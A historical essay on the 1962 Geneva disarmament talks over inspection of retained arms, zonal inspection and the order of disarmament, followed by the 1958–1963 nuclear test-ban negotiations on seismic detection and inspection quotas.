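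The American outline also included observation posts at ports, railway centres, main roads, river crossings and air bases, to report on troop movements. Clemens and Griffiths describe similar posts, which the Soviet Union had proposed in May 1955 to guard against surprise attack. The two sides' positions had become close on this point because observers at a railway junction can warn of an army on the move without learning where a country keeps its missiles.

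### Who would direct the inspectors

Khrushchev had offered in 1961 to drop the "troika" under general and complete disarmament, but the Soviet draft kept a milder version of the three-bloc idea. Article 2 required the inspecting organization to recruit its staff internationally, with adequate representation of "all three existing groups of States". This recruitment rule did not by itself give any group a veto over inspections, the main Western fear about the troika.

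The United States wanted a single Administrator to run the organization under the direction of a Control Council. The major powers would have permanent seats on the Council and other states would rotate. A General Conference of all the parties would appoint the Administrator on the Council's recommendation. The outline asked for "effective and impartial" administration but did not specify how the Council would vote, so a government could not tell from the text whether its rivals could outvote it on an inspection.

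In his 1962 study, Finkelstein considered letting each side inspect the other directly, so that they would not have to find an impartial staff. But neither this arrangement nor a balanced staff would have removed the Soviet Union's main objection. Under the American outline, the Administrator would pass the inspectors' findings to all the parties, so the United States and the Soviet Union would each have received the results from the other's territory even if every inspector had come from a neutral country.

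### Control over disarmament and control over armaments

Soviet diplomats accepted checks on the weapons that states gave up ("control over disarmament") but not on the weapons they kept ("control over armaments"). Arthur Dean, the US representative in Geneva, answered that the type of control should depend on the obligation. If a state promises to scrap a fixed number of warships, inspectors only need to watch the scrapping. For a percentage cut, a ceiling on troops or a ban on production, they also need to check what remains, for the reasons McCloy had given Khrushchev.

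Finkelstein thought this reasoning was hard to dispute, and it applied to the Soviet plan too. The Soviet draft capped each power's forces at 1.7 million, and in July 1962 the Soviet Union also accepted a 30 per cent cut in conventional arms during the first stage.

The Soviet objection reflected the trade-off between transparency and security. Soviet delegates repeatedly charged that the United States wanted inspection to find targets, and Finkelstein accepted that checking limits on missiles would reveal information of some strategic importance. Soviet officials therefore wanted full inspection only after disarmament, when states would have nothing left to hide.

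Western governments worried that the Soviet Union would keep a hidden reserve of weapons. The Soviet rule, which allowed inspection only of the weapons being destroyed, would do little to reveal one. The American rule also covered the weapons each side kept, so a country would have to show its remaining forces to a rival that was still armed.

Finkelstein suspected that the secrecy the Soviet Union was defending was losing its value. American U-2 aircraft had already photographed much of the country, and he thought some American satellites were probably doing the same. If the United States already knew where the launch sites were, inspectors would add little to the danger. But Soviet officials could not be sure how much the Americans knew, and inspections would have confirmed whatever the Americans had only guessed.

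### How zonal inspection would work

Zonal inspection was the American attempt to reconcile the two rules. Finkelstein associates the idea with Louis Sohn, a professor at Harvard University. The United Nations text presents it as one example of how to relate the extent of inspection to the amount of disarmament and to the risk that violations would pose. The procedure has five steps:

1. Each country divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
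2. At the start of each step of disarmament, it declares the total weapons, forces and relevant activities in every zone, without giving their exact locations.
3. The other side chooses which zones to open, according to an agreed timetable.
4. The country then reveals the exact locations within the chosen zone. Inspectors search it from the air and on the ground with free access, while other arrangements guard against anyone moving weapons in or out.
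5. The zone stays open, and inspectors move on to others until they have covered the whole country by the end of disarmament.

The order of the second and third steps matters because a country must commit itself to a figure for every zone before it knows which one the inspectors will visit. Suppose it declares 90 missiles in each of ten zones but has 100 in each. If inspectors find everything in the first zone they open, they will discover the lie. If the country understates the figure in only one zone, it may escape detection for years. The scheme is a form of sampling, like a factory's checks on a few items from each batch, except that a government may try to defeat it.

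Joseph Godber, the British representative, defended the proposal on the day the United States submitted it, at the 23rd meeting of the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1962). He proposed that inspectors could enter 10 per cent of the zones once countries had cut 10 per cent of their arms, and 20 per cent once the cuts reached 20 per cent. The American outline contains no such figures. Godber argued that his ratio respected the Soviet principle that "the percentage of inspection must not exceed the percentage of disarmament".

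Godber also argued that the Soviet position was inconsistent. Zorin had accepted continuing control over factories that used to make nuclear delivery vehicles, to prevent secret production, and Godber saw no reason to exclude other weapons from the same principle. He said that calling every check on remaining forces espionage put the other delegations in an impossible position, and that if Zorin rejected the zones, he was obliged to suggest an alternative. Godber thought a subcommittee might study the problem, but noted that nobody had taken up this suggestion when he made it before.

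### The charge of espionage

On 24 April, according to Finkelstein, Zorin called control over armaments a legalized system of international espionage. The Soviet side did not accept that opening zones gradually made inspecting retained arms more legitimate. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Forty-Ninth Meeting* (1962) shows the Romanian delegate Gheorghe Macovescu still objecting on 5 June to control "not over disarmament but over armaments".

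Godber's ratio did not answer the Soviet concern, although the word "espionage" was polemical. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles spread evenly over ten zones. By the end of the first stage of the American plan, it has cut them to 700 and opened three zones, so its rival knows where 210 of them are but not the other 490. The second stage leaves 350 missiles, and if six zones are open by then, only 140 are still hidden. The country has given up 65 per cent of its missiles, but the number it can protect by secrecy has fallen by 86 per cent, from 1,000 to 140.

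The same calculation applies to both countries, but Soviet military strength depended more on secrecy. The zones also covered only territory, and the outline did not explain how inspectors would count missiles aboard submarines at sea, such as the American Polaris force. Each country would also have to declare totals for all its zones before the first inspection. The Soviet government had reason to keep its total secret, because it had fewer long-range missiles than many Americans believed.

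The American proposal can be defended as an outline in which negotiators could have changed the number of zones, their size and the pace of opening. They could also have delayed access to missile sites or treated submarines separately. Zorin had said that his delegation would study other proposals. A subcommittee like the one Godber suggested would have been a sensible place to test whether any version was acceptable. By refusing one, the Soviet Union left its negotiating partners with little more than a slogan to answer.

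### The chance of finding a hidden stock

A second illustration, also the author's own, shows how likely inspectors would be to find a hidden stock. Suppose a country has ten zones, the other side opens three at random, and inspectors find whatever those three contain. A stock hidden in a single zone has a 30 per cent chance of discovery. If the country splits the stock between two zones, the chance that all three inspections miss it is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 per cent, so the chance that inspectors find at least part of it is about 53 per cent.

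| Zones opened | Chance of finding a stock in one zone | Chance of finding a stock split between two zones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% |
| 6 | 60% | 87% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% |

A government that wants to cheat should therefore keep its hidden weapons together. This is easier with a small force, because a large one needs more bases, crews and supplies. So the zones work best against large violations, which are the ones that matter early in disarmament. If each country still has 700 missiles, a hidden stock of 20 adds about 3 per cent to one side's force. A 30 per cent chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government from risking the treaty for so small a gain.

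As McCloy had warned Khrushchev, hidden weapons become more valuable as the agreed forces shrink. The same 20 missiles would add about 6 per cent to a force of 350, but would give their owner a monopoly once the other side had destroyed its last missile. The chance of finding them also rises as more zones open, but it reaches 100 per cent only if inspectors miss nothing. If inspectors overlooked a well-hidden stock half the time, it would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving even with all ten zones open. Clemens and Griffiths quote the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, as saying in 1955, "It is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control."

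The American text required the inspecting side to choose the zones but did not specify whether the choice should be random. In practice it would not be, and the inspecting side could use its intelligence to pick suspicious zones. This would improve the odds of catching a cheat, but Finkelstein pointed out that it would also let a well-informed government choose the zones that served its military interests. The inspected country might respond by drawing the zone boundaries to protect its most sensitive sites.

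Finkelstein saw a case for starting with light inspection. Under the American plan, a country that kept its word while its rival cheated would fall behind by less than 10 per cent in any one year, which he thought should be tolerable. Governments could therefore begin with inspections that would catch only dangerous violations, then make inspection stricter as the cuts became deeper. Supporters hoped that experience would build confidence. Critics wanted strict inspection from the start, because governments would need it eventually and accepting it early would show that they were serious. The zones were a compromise between these approaches, but they still required the Soviet Union to accept the principle of counting retained arms in the first year.

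### Inspection in the United States

The American plan would also have opened the United States to inspection. Soviet officials or their allies would have chosen which American zones to inspect, and inspectors would have had free access within them to check weapons and forces from the air and on the ground. Finkelstein doubted that even an open society could easily accept inspection that might compromise industrial and commercial secrets. He also thought any inspection system would have to reassure Congress, among others.

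American officials had worried about disclosure at home since at least the CIA's estimate of 1951, but the Soviet refusal meant they never had to ask the Senate to approve foreign inspectors, so it is uncertain whether the United States would have carried out its own proposal. The offer could still have been sincere, but it was easier to make while Moscow seemed certain to reject it.

### Attempts at compromise in the summer of 1962

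By June the co-chairmen had produced a working draft of the treaty's general obligations, with the words they disagreed on in brackets. On 5 June the Indian delegate, Arthur Lall, suggested ways to remove the brackets. He said the differences were not as deep as they appeared and would largely disappear once the members had agreed on the rest of the treaty. For the passage on nuclear weapons, he proposed keeping both sides' wording. His other suggestions dealt with time limits, military spending, relations between states and the planned UN force.

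Lall did not offer a solution for retained arms, and his method would not have produced one. Although negotiators can often combine two descriptions of the same aim, they cannot combine a rule that lets inspectors count the remaining missiles with one that forbids it. Vaguer wording would have repeated the ambiguity of 1961. In April, the eight non-aligned members had submitted a joint proposal on nuclear testing, which both sides accepted as a basis for talks, but the committee's list of documents up to 1 June contains no similar proposal from them on retained arms.

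The United States revised its plan on 6 August, after Soviet delegates had complained that the first stage would let countries scrap old weapons while building better ones. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting* (1962), Dean proposed to ban the production and testing of new types of weapon from the beginning. A country could replace a lost or worn-out weapon only with another of the same type, so a new B-52 bomber could replace an old B-52 but not a different aircraft. Countries also could not expand their arms factories.

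These changes would have simplified the inspectors' work. The original outline required them to compare the "destructive capability" of different missiles and bombers, which the negotiators had no agreed way to measure. Under the revised plan, they could count weapons by type. The revision addressed a complaint about modernization but did not resolve the dispute over retained arms. Inspectors would still have had to check remaining stocks and look for undeclared factories.

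At the same meeting the Canadian delegate, E. L. M. Burns, argued that the Soviet Union could not avoid the problem by destroying every delivery vehicle in the first stage. Zorin had promised that inspectors could verify all the destruction, anywhere on Soviet territory. Burns called this half an answer, because inspectors also had to establish that no other missiles existed. The Western powers would not destroy their last missiles until they were sure of this, so inspectors might have to search the whole Soviet Union before the destruction began. The search would reveal the location of every Soviet missile while the West still had its own, as Soviet officials said they feared.

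Burns said that Zorin had in effect treated the question as a detail to settle after everyone accepted the principle of total elimination. He added that inspection would give the Soviet Union the same kind of information about Western missiles. This was a fair reply to the charge that only one side would benefit, although equal access could still do more harm to the side that relied more on secrecy. Burns thought inspectors could verify the elimination of missiles if states spread it over three stages, but the Soviet Union wanted it completed in the first stage.

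## The Geneva dispute over the order of disarmament, and how the talks ended

The negotiators in Geneva had not settled what inspectors could look at, and they also disagreed about which weapons to give up first. The Soviet Union wanted to begin with everything that could carry a nuclear weapon. The United States wanted to cut all major weapons by the same percentage at the same time. The order mattered because a country that disarms in stages has to feel safe after every stage, not only the last.

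### The two plans stage by stage

The Soviet draft treaty and the American outline both had three stages. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Communication dated 31 May 1962 from the Co-Chairmen* (1962) contains the Soviet draft, and the United Nations circulated the American outline.

| Subject | Soviet draft, March 1962 | US outline, April 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, bombers and other carriers of nuclear weapons | All destroyed in stage I | 30 per cent cut in stage I, half of the rest in stage II |
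| Foreign bases | All closed in stage I | No closures required in stage I |
| Nuclear weapons | Destroyed in stage II | Production of weapons material ends in stage I, stocks fall later |
| Conventional arms | Cut in proportion to troops | 30 per cent cut in stage I, half of the rest in stage II |
| Troops of each major power | 1.7 million after stage I, 1 million after stage II | 2.1 million after stage I |
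| Length of stages | 15, 15 and 12 months | Three years, three years, then no fixed length |
| UN force | National units at the Security Council's disposal | A UN Peace Force from stage II |

Some of the Soviet limits would have applied from the first day of the first stage. Warships would have had to stay in their own territorial waters, and aircraft able to carry nuclear weapons could not have flown abroad. The draft would also have cancelled every treaty right to keep a base in another country.

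Under the American plan, the second stage would have halved what remained after the first, leaving 35 per cent of the original stock for the third.

The two governments also disagreed about what would protect states as their own forces shrank. The American outline relied on a UN Peace Force. Under the Soviet draft, states would promise troops to the Security Council, but the troops would stay in their national armies under their own commanders. Any permanent member of the Council could veto their use. Zorin warned against outside regulation that might "impede the national liberation movement", according to Clemens and Griffiths. Under the Soviet draft, a small American ally would have lost its American garrison within 15 months and relied instead on a force whose use the Soviet Union could veto.

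### Two meanings of balance

Clemens and Griffiths write that destroying delivery vehicles and closing overseas bases in the first stage would have deprived the United States and Britain of their main means of deterrence. American troops would have gone home across the Atlantic, while a Soviet army of up to 1.7 million remained on the same continent as Western Europe. Nuclear weapons would have existed until the second stage. Western delegates argued that a government could still deliver them by civil aircraft or merchant ship, as the Soviet delegate Semyon Tsarapkin acknowledged in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Eighty-Third Meeting* (1962).

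Soviet officials thought the American plan would preserve an American advantage. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 1273rd Meeting* (1962), the Czechoslovak delegate, Jiří Hájek, said the United States had several thousand delivery vehicles, so a 30 per cent cut would barely affect its ability to launch a surprise attack. Tsarapkin added that the Soviet Union would give up nearly a third of its intercontinental missiles, the basis of its defence, while American bombers and missiles stayed at bases around its borders.

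Equal percentage cuts can hurt the weaker side even though they leave the ratio unchanged. In a hypothetical example, country A has five times as many missiles as country B, and one in ten of B's missiles would survive a surprise attack.

| Point in the process | A's missiles | B's missiles | B's missiles that survive an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
| After stage I | 700 | 140 | 14 |
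| After stage II | 350 | 70 | 7 |

If A needs two missiles for each target, it always has 60 per cent of its force left after the attack. But B can answer with 20 missiles at the start and only 7 at the end of the second stage, which A might decide it could survive. The zonal inspections in the American plan would have increased B's worry by showing A where to aim.

The Soviet plan would have removed this danger by eliminating both countries' missiles and bombers, but it would have created another imbalance. The outcome of a war in Europe would then have depended on each side's armies and how far they had to travel. Hájek replied that the US Secretary of Defense had described NATO's conventional forces as superior. If the West really feared Soviet troops, he said, it could have proposed deeper cuts instead of the higher ceiling of 2.1 million. This was a fair point, although a comparison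 of total forces does not show whose troops could reach Germany first.

Both sides appealed to the 1961 principles, under which no state was to gain a military advantage at any stage. Tsarapkin said the American plan violated this condition by leaving foreign bases in place. In the same UN debate as Hájek, the Turkish delegate cited the joint statement to argue that members of defensive alliances must remain secure throughout. The text did not define balance, so it allowed both readings.

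The Soviet Union had earlier proposed a different order. Khrushchev's 1959 plan left nuclear weapons and missiles until the last stage, after states had disbanded their armies. France then suggested starting with delivery vehicles, and in June 1960 the Soviet Union moved them to the first stage, together with foreign bases. Clemens and Griffiths conclude that either order would have radically altered the balance between nuclear and conventional forces.

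### A timetable and a review in the same treaty

The Soviet draft promised complete disarmament in four years, with six months to set up the inspecting organization and 42 months for the three stages that followed. This schedule left no time for delay, yet Article 1 also followed the 1961 principles in requiring a review and a decision before each new stage.

If inspectors found in the fourteenth month that one country had destroyed only four fifths of its bombers, the timetable would still require the second stage to begin a month later. But Article 1 forbids the second stage to begin until the organization confirms that the first is complete. The draft provides for a review in the last three months of each stage, but it has no procedure for extending a stage. Clemens and Griffiths noticed the same contradiction.

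The American outline allowed for delay. Under the April text, which the United States amended in August, a Control Council would review the first stage in its last three months. If a permanent member of that council objected, it could have the stage extended by up to three months. If it still objected, the question would go to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The United States or the Soviet Union could therefore have stopped disarmament while it still had 70 per cent of its major weapons.

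A third country could also have blocked disarmament. Under the American plan, the second stage could begin only when all "militarily significant" states had joined the treaty. France was boycotting the committee, and the People's Republic of China had no seat at the United Nations. The Albanian delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee that the People's Republic would recognize no agreement in which it had not officially taken part. The Soviet draft could have been blocked even before the first stage, because it could not enter into force until every permanent member of the Security Council, including France, had ratified it.

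Each method carried a risk that the other was meant to prevent. A firm timetable could force a country to disarm while its rival cheated, and an open-ended review could let a country benefit from the first stage and then refuse to continue. The 1961 principles called for both methods but did not specify which should prevail when they conflicted.

### Soviet concessions from July to September 1962

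Between July and September the Soviet Union changed several of its terms. On 16 July it dropped its proposal to cut conventional arms in proportion to troops and accepted the American figure of 30 per cent for the first stage, with a further 35 per cent of the original stock in each of the next two. But the American cut covered major weapons such as tanks and large guns, which inspectors could count fairly easily, while the Soviet amendment covered all arms. Clemens and Griffiths thought this would create a "staggering problem" with light weapons, which are easy to hide.

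On the same day, the Soviet Union accepted several American proposals for reducing the risk of accidental war, including exchanges of military missions and a rapid link between heads of government. It also proposed banning large joint manoeuvres by two or more countries, which would have ended NATO exercises.

On 24 July Gromyko offered to lengthen the process from four years to five. Tsarapkin later explained that the first stage would last two years. Gromyko also offered a troop level of 1.9 million, halfway between the two sides' figures.

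The compromise on troops was inexact because the two sides counted different people. The Soviet draft's figure of 1.7 million included civilian employees of the armed forces, whereas the American figure of 2.1 million covered only full-time uniformed personnel. A country with 1.6 million soldiers and 300,000 civilian employees would just meet a ceiling of 1.9 million under the Soviet definition, but would be 300,000 below it under the American one. The negotiators would have had to agree on whom to count before the ceiling had a clear meaning.

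The Soviet side made most of the recorded changes in position during these months. The American amendments of August dealt with the transition between stages and the production of new weapons, but did not change the 30 per cent cut in missiles or the timing of base closures. The early Soviet concessions did not resolve the main dispute either, because a longer first stage would still have ended with no missiles, no bombers and no American bases abroad.

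### The nuclear umbrella

On 21 September 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, made a concession closer to the main dispute in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He agreed that when the two powers destroyed their other missiles, each could keep a "strictly limited and agreed number" of intercontinental missiles, as well as anti-aircraft and anti-missile missiles, on its own territory until the end of the second stage of disarmament. American scientists had suggested this "nuclear umbrella" two years earlier at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on arms control.

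Gromyko said the missiles would guard against a state that broke the treaty by hiding some of its own. Hidden missiles are most dangerous when the other side has none. If both countries openly keep 50 and one hides 20 more, the other can still retaliate. The umbrella would therefore have made minor cheating much less dangerous, and inspectors would not have needed to find every hidden missile.

The offer's value depended on details that Gromyko did not give. The number of missiles had to be large enough for some to survive an attack, but Tsarapkin said it must also be too small for a world-wide nuclear war. It also had to take account of missile defences, since a defence that could not stop hundreds of missiles might stop a few dozen. The offer excluded bombers and submarines, two of the main American strengths. Missiles at known sites on land are also easier to attack than missiles at sea.

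The umbrella also revived the dispute over inspection. Each power would have kept some of the most dangerous weapons, and its rival would want to know that it had no more than the agreed number. On 27 March 1963 the Soviet delegate said for the first time that inspectors could visit the launch pads of these missiles. This was a real change from the Soviet refusal to allow any check on weapons that a state kept, but inspectors would have been able to visit only the declared sites, not search for others.

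### The demand for agreement in principle

The committee met again on 26 November 1962, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States had forced the Soviet Union to withdraw its missiles. Tsarapkin said the crisis had confirmed the need to close foreign bases. Dean, for the United States, concluded from it that some governments would secretly seek a military advantage, so agreements could not rest on good faith.

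Dean said the umbrella deserved "careful explanation, clarification and exploration in depth". Tsarapkin refused to discuss the number, type or location of the missiles until the Western governments accepted the principle behind the offer. He asked why they should "argue about details and go over maps" if the two sides disagreed about where to begin. By accepting the principle, he meant agreeing to eliminate delivery vehicles and foreign bases in the first stage, with the umbrella as a limited exception.

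The Soviet position made some sense. If the United States had proposed keeping several hundred missiles, the exception would have turned the Soviet plan into something like the American one, and Tsarapkin said that a large nuclear umbrella would leave the world much as it was. But the United States could not tell whether giving up its bases was safe without knowing how many missiles it would keep. Accepting the principle first would also have left it with less to bargain with over the number.

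In 1961 the governments had already tried agreeing on principles first, and each could use the resulting text against the other. They could have avoided repeating this by discussing both questions provisionally, with neither side bound until it had seen the whole package. For example, a group of experts might have compared umbrellas of 50, 100 and 200 missiles. When the session ended on 20 December, the Soviet delegates had still not clarified the proposal.

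### How narrower measures replaced disarmament

The talks on general and complete disarmament did not end on a particular day. In the same 26 November speech, Dean said the committee could not expect full agreement on even the first stage before the end of the year. His first priority was a nuclear test ban, followed by measures against accidental war. Tsarapkin also accepted that separate measures could be useful.

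On 5 April 1963, the Soviet delegate agreed to a direct communications link with Washington "immediately, without waiting for general and complete disarmament", as Clemens and Griffiths report. This was the first sign in the record that the two powers would agree to a measure separately from the rest of the disarmament plans. They signed the "hot line" agreement on 20 June and, with Britain, the partial test ban treaty in August. On 17 October, the General Assembly endorsed their understanding not to put nuclear weapons into orbit.

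All three measures were in the first stage of both disarmament plans by July 1962, when the Soviet Union added the communications link to its plan. The first stage of both plans also included a promise not to spread nuclear weapons to other countries, which became the basis of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. None of these measures required a government to reduce its forces or close a base, so governments could accept them without first settling the order of disarmament.

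Discussion of general and complete disarmament continued, and in September 1963 Gromyko said the umbrella could last until the end of the whole process, not just the second stage. The next year a Czechoslovak delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that its work on general and complete disarmament had been almost entirely about delivery vehicles, and the umbrella in particular. In the session that began in January 1964, the United States also proposed a separate freeze on strategic delivery vehicles, which the Soviet Union rejected. *Eighteen Nation Disarmament Conference*, US Senator Clark's report on a three-day visit in 1966, still lists general and complete disarmament among the main topics, along with non-proliferation and a full test ban, and describes little progress on any of them.

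The best date for the change is therefore between April and October 1963. Before then, the two powers had agreed on none of the measures in their plans. Afterwards they reached agreements separately, while the committee kept debating the plans for at least three more years.

### Whether either side wanted its plan accepted

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee argued in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962) that the plans were moves in a propaganda contest. In their account, each power included at least one condition, a "joker", that its rival could not accept, so the rival had to refuse and take the blame. Possible jokers in the 1962 plans include the Soviet demand that American bases close in the first stage and the American demand to inspect the weapons that the Soviet Union kept.

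However, a frightened government might have written the same conditions sincerely, so the texts alone cannot show whether a government meant them. Better evidence comes from what governments did when a rival accepted their terms, and from what officials wrote when they did not expect the other side to read it.

The clearest evidence of American reluctance comes from 1955. On 10 May that year, the Soviet Union adopted Western positions on troop levels, the timing of nuclear disarmament and a single inspecting body. The French delegate said it looked "too good to be true". In September, however, the US representative, Harold Stassen, withdrew his country's terms, including those the Soviet Union had accepted, by placing a "reservation" on all the positions it had taken before that summer's summit. Reluctance was not his only reason. The Soviet Union had also acknowledged in its proposal that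 inspectors could not find every hidden nuclear weapon, and the US government wanted more research on the problem.

American documents from 1961 suggest that the US disarmament plan was a serious proposal, though it was clearly also meant to influence public opinion. McCloy (1961), in *Memorandum from McCloy to President Kennedy*, told the president that Stevenson would soon comment on the plan's "marketability at the U.N.", and described it as designed both for presentation to the General Assembly and for negotiation. The memorandum also shows that one issue still divided the US government. The Defense Department wanted cuts in missiles and bombers only alongside cuts in troops and conventional arms, a concern that American delegates later raised in Geneva. Defence officials would have had less reason to argue about this in secret if they had thought the plan was only for show.

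Clemens and Griffiths think that the Soviet Union neither expected nor sought serious negotiations on its comprehensive plans of 1957 to 1962, and put them forward mainly for propaganda while it discussed smaller measures in earnest. They also point out that in 1959, the year of Khrushchev's disarmament speech, Soviet authorities began to publish Lenin's instructions for the 1922 Genoa conference. Lenin had recommended a "broad pacifist program" and predicted that "we will win even if Genoa fails".

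This verdict should be treated with some caution. Clemens and Griffiths wrote under contract to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and Nogee contributed to their study, so it is not independent support for his thesis. They inferred Soviet motives largely from the proposals and the conduct of the talks. Lenin's instructions were also useful to Soviet leaders for defending their dealings with the West against Chinese criticism. And Clemens and Griffiths rank the Soviet position of late 1962, with the umbrella, among the more feasible ones. If the first-stage elimination of all missiles was a joker, Gromyko weakened it in September 1962 and again a year later. His government's refusal to discuss the details between those dates is the best evidence that he was not trying very hard to reach an agreement.

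The two explanations, insecurity and propaganda, are compatible. A government can safely propose to abolish its army if it is confident that its rival will find the first step too dangerous. Real insecurity explains why neither power would accept the other's order of disarmament, and the contest for public opinion helps explain why they made so little effort to find another. But propaganda alone does not explain the failure, because it did not prevent agreement on smaller subjects. On 26 April 1963 the Soviet delegate made what Clemens and Griffiths call a "blistering attack" on the Western powers. At the same meeting, the American delegate first mentioned a possible agreement on the hot line, which the two governments signed eight weeks later.

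## The nuclear test ban, 1958–1963

In 1958, while the disarmament talks were failing, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They started with the technical question of whether one country could detect another's tests. Public alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust from explosions in the open air, had made the subject urgent. In 1954 fallout from an American test in the Pacific had reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

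### The control system of 1958

On 1 July 1958 scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for American intelligence officers, Scoville reports that the Soviet delegates spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. They gave up on that promise, and by 21 August the two sides had agreed on a system.

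How hard a test is to detect depends on where it takes place. An explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio signal and radioactive debris that the wind carries across borders. Under the ocean, even a small explosion makes a sound that instruments can pick up 10,000 kilometres away. The debris from a deep underground explosion stays underground, so distant observers can detect only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also produce.

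The experts recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land, about ten ships, and aircraft to collect debris. Each post would have about 30 specialists, and posts in earthquake regions would stand about 1,000 kilometres apart. The system would have a good chance of identifying explosions as small as one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT, unless they were underground. It could distinguish 90 per cent of earthquakes from underground explosions only if the earthquakes were at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. That would leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year for inspectors to investigate.

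The number of posts was a compromise. American experts calculated that reliable identification at one kiloton would take about 650 posts, while the Soviet delegation proposed about 100. The Western team then suggested a threshold of five kilotons, which required 160 to 170 posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. The Soviet experts accepted the higher figure. After weeks of resistance, they also accepted flights over national territory to collect debris. The country being overflown would supply the aircraft and allow foreign observers on board.

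The experts did not settle who would send the inspectors. Western governments wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The three powers took up such questions in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and within days all of them had stopped testing. The Western governments at first tied a test ban to progress on other kinds of disarmament, but they dropped this condition in January 1959, as Clemens and Griffiths record. The Soviet Union restored the link in June 1961, when it told the West to accept its terms or merge the talks with those on general disarmament.

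### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

In 1958 seismologists relied on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. The experts wanted at least five stations to record this movement clearly. The Western team refused to rely on existing stations because a government could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires in its own seismograph.

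Background vibrations often hide the first movement. Underground tests in the Hardtack II series, held in Nevada in October 1958, suggested that this was a bigger problem than the experts had thought. Based on the new data, the experts' network would fail to identify about 1,500 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, or about 300 with better instruments. American negotiators presented the findings in January 1959, and the Soviet delegation questioned their motives.

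The American estimates later proved far too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, find that US government seismologists overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect. They also misjudged the relation between an explosion's yield and its seismic magnitude, which has the form

*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*

where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* depend largely on the local rock. In 1960 both sides were considering a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The yield at that magnitude depends heavily on which numbers one uses.

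| Basis | Formula | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|
| US estimate around 1960 | *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log₁₀ *Y* | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published in 1981 | *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y* | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet site, published in 1992 | *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y* | about 2.5 kilotons |

American officials thought such a ban would leave the Soviet Union free to test weapons of almost 20 kilotons. The real limit would have been about an eighth of that at the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing. According to the National Security Archive (2003), a research institute in Washington, the earthquake figures took longer to correct because the US Air Force's work was classified and few people could examine it.

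A second discovery made the problem look worse. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock and sends out strong seismic waves. In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would put too little pressure on the walls to deform the rock permanently. The seismic signal might then be up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely, which would make a 20-kiloton test look like a 2-kiloton one.

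Soviet scientists accepted Latter's theory when they heard it in late 1959, but said nobody had shown that it would work in practice. Their government asked why a country that wanted a treaty was spending money on ways to evade it. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the theory, though the effect was smaller than Latter had calculated. But in 1962 American planners expected to need a year and $3.2 million to prepare a cavity for a test of only 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not begun construction, even though they had no need to hide the work. Cheating on a large scale would therefore have been difficult, but this evidence came too late for the negotiators.

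### The yearly number of inspections

Inspectors would go to the area where seismographs had located a suspicious event and look for signs of a test, such as a recently used mine shaft. If they found good reason for suspicion, they might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought a deep explosion would be very difficult to identify even with such a search.

The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested fixing the number of inspections in advance. This offered a way round the veto, since visits within the quota would not need a vote. Khrushchev took up the idea in April 1959. He wrote to President Eisenhower that "no large number would be necessary", because the possibility of a visit would discourage cheating. The two sides did not propose specific numbers until 1960.

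| Date | Soviet position | US and British position |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 3 a year | 20 a year |
| November 1961 | None | 12 to 20 |
| December 1962 | 2 to 3 | 8 to 10 |
| April 1963 | 2 to 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | None | A partial ban without inspections |

Negotiators came fairly close to a treaty in the spring of 1960. Both sides accepted a ban on underground tests above magnitude 4.75 and a temporary halt to smaller ones. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the halt. The Soviet Union wanted the halt to last four to five years, and the United States later offered 27 months. The U-2 incident in May damaged relations. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States and Britain stopped accepting any halt that relied on promises alone. In November the Soviet Union withdrew its offer of three inspections.

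Khrushchev renewed the offer on 19 December 1962, writing to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He believed that Arthur Dean had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States would settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only figure Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. This was lower than earlier American figures, and Kennedy had hoped that the Soviet Union would make a matching concession.

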